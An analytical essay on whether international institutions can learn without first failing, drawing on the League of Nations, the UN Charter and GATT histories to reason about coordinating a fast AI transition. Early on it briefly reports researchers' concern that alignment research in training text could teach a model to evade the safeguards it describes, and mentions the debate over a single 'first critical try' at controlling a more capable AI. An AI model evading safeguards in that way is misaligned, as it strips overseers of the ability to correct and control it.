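# Learning by failure or succeeding first time: coordinating institutions in a fast AI transition

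## The claim that institutions learn by failing

International institutions are lasting rules, often backed by an organisation, through which states and other parties coordinate on problems that none of them can solve alone. Many of the best-known ones replaced or repaired an earlier attempt. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945, after the League of Nations failed to prevent a second world war, and they strengthened nuclear inspections in the 1990s, after Iraq concealed a weapons programme from inspectors. People commonly describe this pattern as learning. It takes years, and the world must still be able to try again after the failure. If AI changes economies and armed forces as fast as some of its developers expect, there may not be enough time to learn this way, or a failure may leave no chance to try again. Governments and AI companies may then have to coordinate successfully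 at the first attempt, or find a way to learn without failing first.

John von Neumann, a mathematician then serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission, addressed a similar problem with nuclear weapons in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). According to The Free Press, the essay was the gloomy exception in a Fortune series on what America would be like in 1980. He argued that industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology since the eighteenth century by spreading over more territory, but that they had run out of room to expand because technology's effects were now on the scale of the earth itself.

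Von Neumann considered two sweeping remedies and rejected both. A ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too close to separate, and even military secrecy, he thought, held for perhaps half a decade. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to provide it could exist only if states had already settled their disputes. Abolishing war appealed to him more, but the revulsion against war that followed the First World War had not survived the next serious crisis twenty years later. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. The world would also need new political forms, and he warned that most first guesses about such changes turn out wrong.

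Those last two thoughts are in tension. If most first guesses are wrong, somebody has to notice and correct the errors, yet von Neumann asked for correct decisions. He offered no procedure for getting from wrong guesses to correct decisions. He ended by asking whether the adjustments could come "with the necessary speed", and his most hopeful answer was that humanity had come through similar tests before.

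In July 2026 Caleb Watney applied the phrase to AI in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Watney heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and has a stake in the answer because the essay announces a team that will strengthen the kind of institution he recommends. He objects to treating AI policy as a one-shot game that awaits a master plan, such as a treaty with China or a breakthrough in alignment (the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend). His best evidence is a reversal among safety researchers. Two or three years ago, he writes, they favoured including alignment research in training text so that models would learn what people wanted. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can also teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A legislature that had written the earlier advice into law might now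 be enforcing a harmful rule.

Watney concedes that "we might not have the luxury of a decade" of ordinary trial and error, and he wants to compress the learning into a few years. He suggests chartering two or three organisations to pursue the same mission in different ways, or building technical bodies outside government and attaching them to it later. Governments had a quarter of a century to assemble the treaties and agencies of the nuclear era, and by his account they still regulated both too little and too much. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the ban on atmospheric testing, while nuclear power became almost impossible to build for a generation. Watney therefore keeps von Neumann's method but doubts that the old pace is fast enough. He leaves it largely to experiment to show whether institutions can learn several times faster than they did in the past.

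### Terms

An institution is a lasting set of rules that lets several parties coordinate, whether or not an organisation runs it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an institution even though it has no secretariat of its own.

Institutions learn when the parties change the rules because experience has shown that the old ones did not work, not only because power or interests have shifted. The UN convention on disability rights, in force since 2008, is an example. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, trace its design to a long debate among governments and campaigning groups about the defects of earlier human rights treaties.

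A revision cycle is the sequence of noticing a failure, agreeing on a new rule and bringing it into force, and the cycle time is how long that takes. Haas and Haas (1995), in *Learning to Learn*, describe one such cycle at the World Bank. In the early 1980s American campaigners warned that large projects with Bank funding were helping to destroy the Amazon rainforest. The Bank's president first set up a separate environmental department, which had no leverage over the divisions that ran the projects. Later he placed environmental staff inside those divisions. From 1989 the Bank required an environmental impact assessment for every major project. The cycle time was between six and nine years, including one failed attempt at a fix.

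Experimentalist governance is a way of making rules in which the parties set provisional goals, try their own methods of reaching them, compare their results with their peers', and then revise both the goals and the methods. *Experimentalist Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2012) illustrates this with the EU's Water Framework Directive. Member states share a general goal of clean water, but each writes its own plans for its river basins and updates them every six years.

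Adaptive regulation is more modest, since a single regulator can do it. The rules include scheduled reviews or triggers, so that they change as evidence arrives. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years.

Lock-in means that nobody can any longer change a rule or a distribution of power without unacceptable losses. The UN Security Council veto comes close, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five states that hold the veto.

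### Learning and mere adaptation

In *When Knowledge Is Power*, the political scientist Ernst Haas (1991) distinguishes learning from adaptation. An organisation adapts when it adds or drops activities, or looks for better means, without questioning the theory of cause and effect behind its programme. It learns when its members question that theory, and with it their purposes, in light of consensual knowledge, which is an account of causes that the interested parties generally accept and that stays open to challenge. Organisations change their rules all the time, but by this test most of these changes are not learning. The World Health Organization adapted when it altered its family-planning programmes to include new contraceptives, as did the International Monetary Fund when it created temporary lending facilities without changing its thinking about balances of payments.

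Haas's main example of learning is again the World Bank. Its task in 1945 was to rebuild Europe, by 1955 to spur industrial growth in poor countries, and by 1975 to eliminate poverty there. Haas counts this as learning, rather than adaptation, because the Bank didn't just add each new task to the earlier ones but connected them through a new theory of development. In the late 1960s economists began to doubt that the benefits of dams and roads would trickle down to the poor, and they claimed to have techniques for helping poor people directly.

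The same episode makes it hard to distinguish learning from a shift in interests. The donor countries that dominated the Bank accepted the new theory, which also suited their interests, and imposed it on borrowing countries, which often opposed it. Haas sees no contradiction here, since people normally need power to turn knowledge into policy. But when classifying a historical case, the order of events is weak evidence of learning. A new rule that follows a disaster may owe more to who won the war than to what people learned from the disaster. Telling which mattered more requires looking at what the negotiators believed had gone wrong and whether they would have changed the rule without that belief.

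Haas wrote, "Adaptive behavior is common, whereas true learning is rare." Four years later, Haas and Haas examined how thirteen international organisations had responded to environmental problems since 1987, when a UN commission's report put all of them under pressure to reform. They found that only the UN Environment Programme and the World Bank had fully learned. The World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization had partly learned, and UNESCO had units that learned, though the organisation as a whole did not. Most of the rest had added a few disconnected activities to their existing work. The sample covers one issue over less than a decade, and Haas and Haas judged mandates, programmes and staffing more than effects on the environment. Even so, few of the thirteen organisations learned despite having strong reasons to.

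Haas calls adaptation a considerable achievement for organisations that face conflicting demands from their members, and it may be enough when the failure is a loophole or a missed deadline. It is not enough when the theory behind the rule is wrong, as in Watney's example of the training data, where researchers changed their minds about what causes a model to misbehave.

### The argument in premises

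The case for saying that coordination on AI gets no ordinary second chance runs as follows.

1. Durable international institutions mostly came from the failure and revision of earlier ones.
2. A revision cycle takes years.
3. A fast AI transition allows only a few years.
4. Some failures in that transition would be irreversible: the parties could not try again, or could do so only from a permanently worse position.
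5. Coordination on AI must therefore succeed at the first attempt, or the parties must learn in some way other than by failing and revising.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and establishing it would require comparing successful repairs with institutions that worked from the beginning and failures from which nobody learned. Haas's findings give some reason to doubt the premise. He observes that international organisations very seldom die and seldom learn, so many of them must last for decades without collapsing or rethinking much. An institution's survival therefore does not show that an earlier failure taught its members how to build it.

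The evidence for premise 2 is how long past revisions took, such as the World Bank's six to nine years, but they may have taken much longer than necessary. Watney points out that the United States created NASA, DARPA (its agency for advanced military research) and a national education programme within a year of Sputnik's launch. One frightened government acting alone is a poor model for a treaty negotiation, but the speed suggests that urgency matters. Haas similarly speculated that organisations learn fastest when a crisis coincides with usable knowledge and with officials who stand to gain from the change. Some past institutions may also have revised slowly because little in their field was changing. Bennear and Wiener, writing in The Regulatory Review, argue that the best frequency for reviewing a rule rises with the expected rate of change and falls with the cost of reviewing.

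Premise 3 is a forecast, supported by measured trends in AI capability and the judgement of people close to the work. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, will start within one to two years. He also quotes Joel Becker's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that AI could bring about decades of technological change in a few years. These claims have different consequences. At the World Bank's pace, there would be time for one revision in ten years and none in two. Correction also does not necessarily become impossible when self-improvement starts.

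Premise 4 has to rest on reasoning about mechanisms and on near-disasters. Nobody can support it by counting past cases, because a society that had suffered the worst kind of failure would not be around to count. Von Neumann recalled the saying that the admiral of the British fleet in the First World War could lose the empire in one afternoon, and he feared that a minor nuclear invention might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure. Watney notes that on at least two occasions the nuclear peace depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. Such episodes make irreversible failure credible but do not show how likely it is. The same problem affects the dispute among AI safety researchers over whether humanity gets only one "first critical try" at controlling a system more capable than itself.

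Whether the conclusion follows depends on how T, the time between the first visible failure and the point at which failure becomes irreversible, compares with c, the cycle time. The parties have time for roughly T/c revisions. If T is three years and c is six years, they cannot complete one revision, but cutting c to nine months would let them complete four. Watney's compressed learning cycles would lower c, and his other recommendation, to preserve "option value" so that mistakes stay fixable, would raise T. Neither helps if the first visible failure is irreversible, because T is then zero and the parties can learn only from something short of failure.

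### Two meanings of "right first time"

People who say that coordination on AI must be right first time could mean that the first design must be perfect, with rules that fit the risks from the start because nobody could change them afterwards. If von Neumann was right about first guesses, there is little hope of meeting that demand. They could also mean that the first design must be good enough to survive and allow correction. Such a design could set thresholds in the wrong place or overlook a whole category of risk and still be good enough, as long as no early mistake destroys the ability to fix it and somebody has both the information and the authority to do so. The four premises establish the demand for perfection only if T/c is below one and no other way of learning exists. Otherwise they support the weaker demand.

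Experimentalist institutions aim to be good enough that they can be corrected. Tony Ditta, in a piece for the Harvard Kennedy School on the ideas of the legal scholar Charles Sabel, gives the example of ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research with uncertain prospects. Its directors treat goals as provisional at every stage, from defining a programme to supervising individual projects, and they track the projects closely. But when an energy project fails, the agency loses a grant, so its experience is little evidence of how the method would work where one failure might be final.

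Even an institution that only has to be good enough at first needs a first step, which the parties cannot put off until they have learned more. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that experimentalist regimes are hard to start. Participants with sharply different perspectives may never agree on the broad goals they are meant to revise later, and a single powerful player can veto what others propose even if it cannot impose its own solution. In 2011 they also described several of the international examples as too new to judge how well they would work. An AI agreement with a review clause would not even be good enough if the leading state or company could block every revision that the review recommended.

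## From the League of Nations to the United Nations

US President Woodrow Wilson championed the plan for the League of Nations, which began work in 1920. The winning side of the Second World War replaced it with the United Nations in 1945. Judging whether the winners learned from the League's failure or merely wrote rules that suited them requires knowing how the League was supposed to work and what went wrong.

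### How the Covenant was meant to stop wars

The League had an Assembly, where every member had one vote, and a smaller Council, where the main victors of the First World War were to sit permanently alongside four elected members. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, relied first on delaying war. Members with a serious dispute had to take it to arbitration, to a court or to the Council. They promised not to go to war until three months after the ruling or the Council's report, and the Council had six months to report.

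If the Council could not settle the dispute, it published recommendations. If all Council members except the parties to the dispute agreed on them, all League members promised not to go to war with a party that complied. Otherwise, each member could take whatever action it thought right, so war remained legal in some cases.

Under Article 16, if a member went to war in breach of these promises, the others would treat this as an act of war against all of them and immediately cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it. The military commitment was weaker, because the Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

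Most other decisions needed the agreement of every member present. This unanimity rule, which critics often blame for the League's paralysis, had exceptions. Votes on procedure needed only a majority, and the parties to a dispute could not block a report on it. Members also applied the rule loosely in practice. In March 1932 the Assembly passed a resolution on the fighting between China and Japan with 44 votes in favour, according to a record at the National Library of New Zealand, while both parties abstained. The British government told Parliament that an abstention counted as an absence, so the resolution had the full effect of unanimity (Hansard, 1932).

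### Manchuria and Ethiopia

Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. In December the League's Council sent a commission of inquiry under the British politician Lord Lytton, which reported in October 1932. According to *After the Enquiry the Lytton Report*, several smaller members, including Sweden, Ireland and Spain, wanted a swift decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to talk Japan into concessions. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a statement based on Lytton's findings by 42 votes to 1, with Japan voting against and Siam abstaining. Time's *The League Crushing Verdict* reported that the recommendations included the withdrawal of Japanese troops and a refusal to recognise the puppet state Japan had set up.

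Japan's vote did not count, so the statement was formally unanimous. The statement had taken seventeen months, and Japan faced no consequences. Members never formally found that Japan had resorted to war, a finding that would have triggered Article 16. In the Assembly's resolution of that day, the League of Nations (1933) recorded only that members would avoid "isolated action" and continue to consult. Japan announced its withdrawal from the League on 27 March.

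The League acted faster over Ethiopia, but only after Italy invaded. Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Walwal, near the border of Italian Somaliland, in December 1934. Ethiopia appealed to the League in January 1935 and again in March, but the Council postponed discussion while Italy shipped troops to East Africa. Italy invaded on 3 October. By 7 October, fourteen states represented on the Council had agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant.

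The minutes in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, show how the Assembly then avoided needing a unanimous vote. Its president invited any delegation that disagreed to speak and treated the silence of the rest as consent. Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented, and fifty members concurred. Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, asked why nobody had talked of sanctions when Japan broke the Covenant.

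Even then, the Assembly only expressed a wish that members coordinate their measures, rather than ordering sanctions. *Entschließungen und Vorschläge über die Anwendung von Maßnahmen* (1936), a German collection of the sanctions texts, attributes this to each state's legal independence under Article 16. Most members did act, and by 31 October 50 states had accepted an arms embargo, 47 a ban on credit and 46 a ban on Italian imports, according to the newspaper report *Nations and Sanctions*, preserved by Papers Past. The measures took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion.

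The League's sanctions against Italy left out oil, coal and iron. Canada proposed adding them, and a League committee agreed in principle on 6 November 1935 to do so once conditions made such an embargo workable, but those conditions never came. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, negotiated a peace plan instead. Their reasons, listed in ibiblio's chronology of the events leading to the Second World War, included a belief that Italy would attack the British fleet if the League imposed oil sanctions, and a French warning that help might be slow to arrive. The United States, which had never joined the League, had already declined to consider joint sanctions. In late January 1936 the League was still appointing experts to study an oil embargo, according to the same chronology. It lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936, according to EBSCO's *League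 of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*.

Japan and Italy both held permanent seats on the Council, but their opposition did not stop the League from reaching a verdict against each. The League lacked members willing to risk a war to enforce those verdicts. Louis John Smith, in a thesis on Britain's part in the Ethiopian crisis, concludes that the League would probably not have imposed sanctions without a British lead, and that Britain would not do anything likely to bring its forces into conflict with Italy's. He therefore calls the episode "not a full test" of whether the League could contain aggression. A better voting rule would not have made the British cabinet more willing to risk war with Italy.

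### Attempts to repair the League

Members revised the Covenant while the League still existed. *The League Covenant and the UN Charter* (Dorn, 2008) sets the two texts side by side and lists amendments to five articles that took effect between 1924 and 1926. These amendments dealt with matters such as sharing expenses and electing the Council's temporary members, but did not change the sanctions article.

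The most ambitious reform proposal came in August 1939 from a committee under Stanley Bruce, a former Australian prime minister. The Bruce Report recommended that a new central committee run the League's economic and social work, and that states outside the League be allowed to take part. It made sense to build on this work. In *The League of Nations and Visions of World Order*, Tsagourias (2020) counts the specialised bodies for health, transport, finance and other technical fields among the League's most successful parts, and reports that they took up more than half of its budget by the late 1930s. But war broke out within days of the report, and the committee never began its work. The proposal would not have repaired the League's failed security system in any case. Reformers inside the League had no remedy for that failure, so they tried to expand its economic and social work instead.

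### Drafting the Charter

Work on a replacement for the League began in the US State Department in 1939 under an official named Leo Pasvolsky, then largely stopped until early 1942. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, gives a fuller account. They wrote it for the research group Forethought to see what the UN's founding might imply for an international agreement on advanced AI. They say it is a rough note based on 20 hours of work and that no specialist has reviewed it, though it draws on two detailed histories. A special subcommittee on international organisation met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943. By the end of 1943, the American draft had the main features of the later UN, including a small council in which each of the four leading Allies held a veto.

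In July 1944 Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States exchanged their plans. The four governments had drawn different lessons from the League, which the historian Andrew Ehrhardt sets out in *Dumbarton Oaks* (2024), an essay for Engelsberg Ideas. British officials blamed cumbersome voting, the Covenant's guarantee of every member's territory and the inaction of the strongest members, so they wanted a council with more power and fewer constraints. China, which had waited in vain for help over Manchuria, wanted to stop any state from voting on a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union had joined the League only in 1934 and was expelled after invading Finland. Its officials wanted a council of great powers that could act only if all of them agreed.

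The British, American and Soviet delegations met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from 21 August 1944. The Soviet Union refused to negotiate on equal terms with China, whose delegation had to wait for a second round of talks and added nothing of substance to the result. The three powers quickly agreed on an assembly, a security council, a court and a secretariat. The talks nearly collapsed over whether a great power could veto action in its own dispute. Britain opposed this, the Soviet Union insisted on it, and the Americans switched from the Soviet position to the British one. The delegations left the question open.

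At Yalta in February 1945 the great powers settled the veto question with a compromise. A permanent member could veto the Security Council's decisions but could not stop it from discussing a subject. Smaller states had no say until the San Francisco conference opened on 25 April. Australia and Canada had already objected to letting a great power veto action in its own dispute, but the sponsoring powers could block amendments, and the basic structure remained almost unchanged. Campaigning groups won modest additions, such as a commission on human rights. Fifty states signed the Charter on 26 June, and it came into force on 24 October.

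### Covenant and Charter compared

The security provisions changed more than the rest of the text. Dorn's comparison makes it possible to line them up.

| Provision | League Covenant | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Unanimity on most matters, but the parties to a dispute could not block a report on it | Seven of eleven Security Council members (later nine of fifteen), including all five permanent members except on procedure |
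| Binding decisions | The Council advised and recommended; each state applied Article 16 for itself | Members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions |
| Force | The Council could recommend military contributions | The Security Council can order military action, using forces that members supply by agreement |
| Great powers | The United States never joined; members could leave after two years' notice | Five named states hold permanent seats; the text has no withdrawal clause |
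| Amendment | Ratification by every Council member and a majority of the Assembly; a state that refused an amendment left the League | Approval by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members |

The Security Council's power to order military action was mostly nominal. The UN Charter's drafters expected a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, to direct forces placed at the Council's disposal. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that Cold War tensions had left the committee effectively defunct by 1948.

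Outside the security chapters, the drafters kept much of the League system. The Permanent Court of International Justice continued as the International Court of Justice. The UN's trusteeship system succeeded the League's system for supervising former colonies of the defeated powers. The International Labour Organization, which governments had created alongside the League, became a UN specialised agency. A new Economic and Social Council took on the kind of coordinating role that the Bruce Report had proposed. Tsagourias quotes a scholar who judged in 1947 that the UN was best understood as "a revised League".

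In its secretariat, the League pioneered an international civil service whose staff owed their loyalty to the organisation rather than to their home governments, though the Covenant did not spell this out. The UN Charter made this practice law by forbidding staff to take instructions from any government and forbidding governments to try to influence them. The Charter also lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to peace before the Security Council on his own initiative, a power that Britain had recommended. The League's Secretary-General could summon the Council in an emergency only when a member asked.

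The UN owes much of its structure to what the League had done well, which complicates the claim that institutions learn by failing. British planners kept the League's economic, social and humanitarian work because they thought it had been a great success, and they overcame Soviet objections to including it.

### Was it learning?

The case for learning is strongest where a new rule addresses a known weakness. During the Ethiopian crisis, each government decided for itself whether sanctions applied and which ones to impose. Under the Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to peace and can require every member to cut off trade. The thinking behind the rules had also changed, which is Haas's test for distinguishing learning from adaptation. The Covenant's drafters expected legal promises, delay and a joint boycott to restrain an aggressor. Gladwyn Jebb, a leading British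 planner, thought the League's machinery was nearly perfect and had failed because the great powers disagreed on essentials. Until they agreed, he argued, "no international machine however perfect will ever work". The planners therefore designed the new organization around the great powers.

Sceptics can attribute the same changes to power politics. The permanent seats went to the winning side. France got one largely because Churchill wanted another European state to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to take it. Some historians go further and describe American plans for the UN as a way to disguise a bid for world domination. Ehrhardt thinks this overstates the Roosevelt administration's aims, since its planners wanted more power but also sincerely believed in internationalism. Still, each government drew a lesson from the League that matched what it already wanted.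 China was weak and wanted limits on strong states, while the Soviet Union had recently been expelled from the League and wanted a guarantee that no majority could act against it.

The drafters would almost certainly have included the veto even without the League's example, so it is not clear evidence that they learned from the League. Van der Merwe and Hadshar call the veto over-determined, because both the US Congress and Stalin demanded one. They also say that Congress had kept the United States out of the League because it had no veto, which is hard to reconcile with the Covenant's requirement of unanimity. Elsewhere they give a better explanation, that Republicans thought the League infringed on American sovereignty. Binding decisions fixed a real defect, but they are not clear evidence of learning either. The permanent members gave up little by accepting them, because each could veto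 any decision it did not want to obey.

Without the United States, the strongest country in the world, the UN would probably have fared as badly as the League. Roosevelt had learned from Wilson's defeat in the Senate how to get a treaty ratified. He brought Republicans into the planning early, and in 1943 both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation. Senator Vandenberg, a leading Republican, became a key figure at San Francisco. The State Department also mailed the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. Pearl Harbor had already weakened isolationism, so these efforts were not the only reason the United States joined. But they are some of the clearest evidence of learning in the episode, because officials identified a specific mistake and changed what they did.

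The League's failure seems to have shaped how the drafters of the UN Charter secured American consent and organised the new organisation's staff and economic work, and to have given them good arguments for a stronger council. The distribution of power in 1945 mostly determined who would control that council.

### Did the veto fix the problem?

The UN Charter took away the power to block action that most states had under the League, and left it with only five. If a smaller state attacks its neighbour and the five agree, the Security Council can order sanctions or military action that bind all states. The League could never do that, so the veto system is an improvement in such cases.

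The Charter is weaker than the Covenant when the aggressor is a permanent member. The League Assembly condemned Japan even though Japan voted against it, and the League imposed sanctions on Italy. Under the Charter's rule, both states could have vetoed any enforcement as permanent members. The drafters kept the League's principle only in part, by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. This requirement does not cover the votes where it would matter most, those on sanctions or force.

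Defenders of the veto can reply that the League's verdicts had little effect. Fifty states condemned Italy, and Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway. A rule that committed the UN to fight a great power would either start a major war or go unenforced, and each unenforced case would make the next promise less credible. The veto also gives the strongest states a reason to stay in the UN. Japan and Germany left the League in 1933, while no permanent member has left the UN, though there are other possible reasons for that.

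The reply is persuasive when the alternative is a war between great powers, but the Soviet Union soon used the veto far more widely, for example against states applying to join the UN. Van der Merwe and Hadshar argue that such obstruction left the UN largely ineffective throughout the Cold War. They suggest that this depended partly on how the powers chose to interpret the rule, though rivalry made a broad interpretation likely. The veto thus corrected a promise that members would not keep, but did so by accepting that the UN would be paralysed whenever the great powers were on opposite sides. Jebb had blamed the same division for the League's failure.

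### What the second attempt cost

The UN Charter entered into force fourteen years after the seizure of Manchuria and ten years after the invasion of Ethiopia. Drafting took up only a small part of that time. Once the State Department's subcommittee started work in 1942, the Americans needed about two years to produce the outline of the UN, and another two to negotiate it with the other powers and bring it into force. Faster drafting would have saved months. The longer delay arose because governments watched the League fail in the 1930s but did not agree to replace it until they were fighting the war it was meant to prevent. That war killed tens of millions of people, and it also helped make the new settlement possible by destroying the aggressors' power to resist it.

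The United Nations was out of date almost at once. The United States carried out the first nuclear test on 16 July 1945, just under three weeks after the Charter was signed in San Francisco. President Truman had known about the bomb since April, but the Charter has no provisions for it. In 1946, governments tried to add control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union blocked it.

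The Charter has also proved hard to revise. It provided for a general conference to review its terms, which members expected to hold in 1955 but never did. According to the United Nations' introduction to the text, the General Assembly approved the first amendments in December 1963, and they came into force in August 1965. They enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. Members have adopted only five amendments, the last of which took effect in 1973, whereas the League amended more of its Covenant in its first seven years. All five adjusted the organisation to its growing membership.

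Members have made some larger changes by reinterpreting the rules. They treat a permanent member's abstention as agreement, much as the League had treated abstention as absence. After a General Assembly resolution in 1971, the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat, including its veto. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia took over its seat on the Security Council, although the Charter still names the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics.

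## From the failed trade organisation of 1948 to GATT and the WTO

The governments that founded the United Nations also wanted a trade agency alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They negotiated the International Trade Organization (ITO), and 53 countries signed the final act of its founding conference in Havana in 1948, but the organization never opened. Countries instead traded under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a stopgap drawn up in 1947. It stayed provisional for 47 years, according to *The GATT years*, a history by its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). GATT's members rewrote its rules several times before they founded the WTO in 1995, and they have found the WTO's rules much harder to change.

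### The organisation that never opened

The ITO was an attempt to learn from failure. In the 1930s governments had raised tariffs, imposed import quotas and traded through preferential blocs, and the League of Nations had failed to arrange a "tariff truce". According to Richard Toye's *The International Trade Organization*, officials had concluded by the 1940s that countries would cheat or free-ride unless an international body enforced common rules, whereas free traders before the First World War had mostly expected each country to open its markets out of enlightened self-interest. The officials' favourite example was the American Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. Toye thinks it did less direct economic damage than its reputation suggests, so the planners were learning partly from a simplified account of what had gone wrong.

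British and American officials agreed on an outline by the end of 1945. Eighteen countries discussed a draft charter in London in 1946, 23 in Geneva in 1947 and 56 in Havana from November 1947. As more countries joined the talks, the draft gained more exceptions. Poorer countries wanted to protect new industries with import quotas, and they pointed out that the draft already excused rich countries from some obligations in hard times. The United States first offered to let the ITO approve such quotas case by case, but at Havana accepted near-automatic approval in certain cases, such as for industries started between 1939 and 1948. It made a similar concession on regional trade preferences and dropped its proposal to give larger economies more votes.

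The resulting charter was far more ambitious than GATT. It covered employment, economic development, foreign investment and commodity prices as well as trade barriers, and it let governments take disputes to the International Court of Justice for a binding decision.

The concessions that won over governments at Havana made the charter harder to get approved in Washington. President Truman (1949) asked Congress to authorise American membership, but Congress never did. Protectionists feared a "superstate" that would override American sovereignty. Business groups that favoured free trade, such as the National Association of Manufacturers, thought the charter had too many exceptions and protected foreign investors too weakly. Some trade unions also opposed it. Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, told a private audience that the charter would stop other countries from doing many things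 they wanted to do, while hardly restraining the United States. He could not use this argument against critics in public, because the other countries had to ratify the charter too.

The Korean War then took up congressional time, and in December 1950 the administration gave up on ratification. Most other governments had been waiting to see what the United States would do. Britain announced in February 1951 that it would not ratify either. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, commented that the organisation could have no real meaning without the Americans. The League of Nations had also suffered from the absence of the United States.

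The ITO may have failed partly because it attempted too much at once. Toye's account gives this some support, since both wings of the opposition objected to provisions that a narrower treaty would have omitted. But the charter's main champions had also left the State Department by 1949, and nobody can say whether Congress would have passed a shorter text during a war. GATT did not need a new vote, because Congress had given the president power to negotiate mutual tariff cuts in 1934 and kept renewing it.

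### Eight rounds of bargaining

The 23 countries that met in Geneva in 1947 bargained over tariffs while they worked on the ITO charter. Pairs of countries traded concessions, and each country then extended its cuts to all participants. They wrote GATT to record these cuts and to stop governments from undoing them by other means, such as discriminatory taxes. They expected the ITO to absorb GATT.

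Members held seven more rounds after that. *The WTO and GATT* (2009) gives their dates, and *The GATT's Starting Point* (Bown and Irwin, 2015) reports the size of the early tariff cuts.

| Round | Dates | Countries | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | GATT itself; average US tariff cut of 26 per cent outside agriculture |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | Average US cut of 3 per cent |
| Torquay | 1951 | 38 | Average US cut of 4 per cent |
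| Geneva | 1956 | 26 | Average US cut of 3 per cent |
| Dillon | 1960–61 | 26 | Average US cut of 4 per cent |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | About 60 | Larger cuts, including in the new common tariff of the European Economic Community |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | About 100 | Side agreements on barriers other than tariffs; first written account of the dispute procedure |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | More than 120 | The WTO; rules on services and intellectual property; binding rulings in disputes |

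The rounds eventually reduced tariffs a great deal. Gallagher's *The First Ten Years of the WTO, 1995-2005* puts the average among GATT members at 4 per cent after the later rounds. How much of the fall happened early is less clear. For decades people repeated that tariffs had averaged 40 per cent in 1947, but Bown and Irwin traced that figure to a 1987 World Bank report that gave no source for it. In *How High Were Tariffs Before the GATT?* (2015), a trade law writer conceded that he had probably used the figure himself in various papers.

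Bown and Irwin estimated the average tariff in 1947 by working backwards from the better-documented period just before the Kennedy Round, when tariffs in the United States, the European Economic Community, Britain and Japan averaged about 14 per cent. The five earlier rounds had together cut tariffs by about 36 per cent, so the 1947 average must have been about 14 ÷ 0.64, or 22 per cent. If it had been 40 per cent, the same cuts would have left it at about 26 per cent before the Kennedy Round. The estimate relies on American cuts, because only the United States published detailed figures. Other countries probably cut less, in which case the 1947 average was lower still. Sources differ even on the American cuts in the first round, which the Hinrich Foundation puts at 35 per cent and the US Tariff Commission's figures put at 21 per cent with agriculture included.

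According to Bown and Irwin, GATT made slow progress after its first year. The four rounds from 1949 to 1961 cut tariffs by only 3 or 4 per cent each, and import quotas and currency controls probably limited their effect on trade. But the early GATT also committed governments not to reverse their cuts, required them to treat members alike, made their trade policies more transparent and gave them a place to settle disputes. Bown and Irwin consider these achievements important though hard to measure. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round were able to build on them.

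### Settling disputes by diplomacy

The clearest case of learning in GATT is how members handled complaints that another member had broken the rules. The agreement had only a short article on the subject. A government had to raise its complaint with the other side first. If they could not agree, the members would jointly investigate and make a recommendation or a ruling, and in a serious case they could let the complainant withdraw some of its own trade concessions. Members had to work out the rest as they went along.

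At first, GATT's members sent complaints to working parties, committees of diplomats that included the governments in dispute. During the 1950s they turned to panels of three to seven delegates from neutral countries. The panels wrote vague rulings that left room to negotiate, and governments almost always complied once the membership had approved them. The legal scholar Robert Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, attributes this to the small number of people involved. Most of the officials had negotiated the ITO charter together, so they knew what they had meant even where the agreement was badly worded. Hudec, who had sat on several trade panels, acknowledges that parts of his account rest on his own experience and on off-the-record conversations.

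Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, counted 207 complaints between 1948 and 1989. Governments brought 53 of them before 1960 but only seven in the 1960s. GATT's members stopped using the procedure for most of that decade because the new European Community wanted time to establish trade arrangements that other members might have challenged, and rich countries did not want to face a growing list of complaints from poor ones. Members revived the procedure in the 1970s, under American pressure, because they had become more worried about barriers other than tariffs. These barriers are hard to bargain away one by one, so governments needed general rules and some way of enforcing them.

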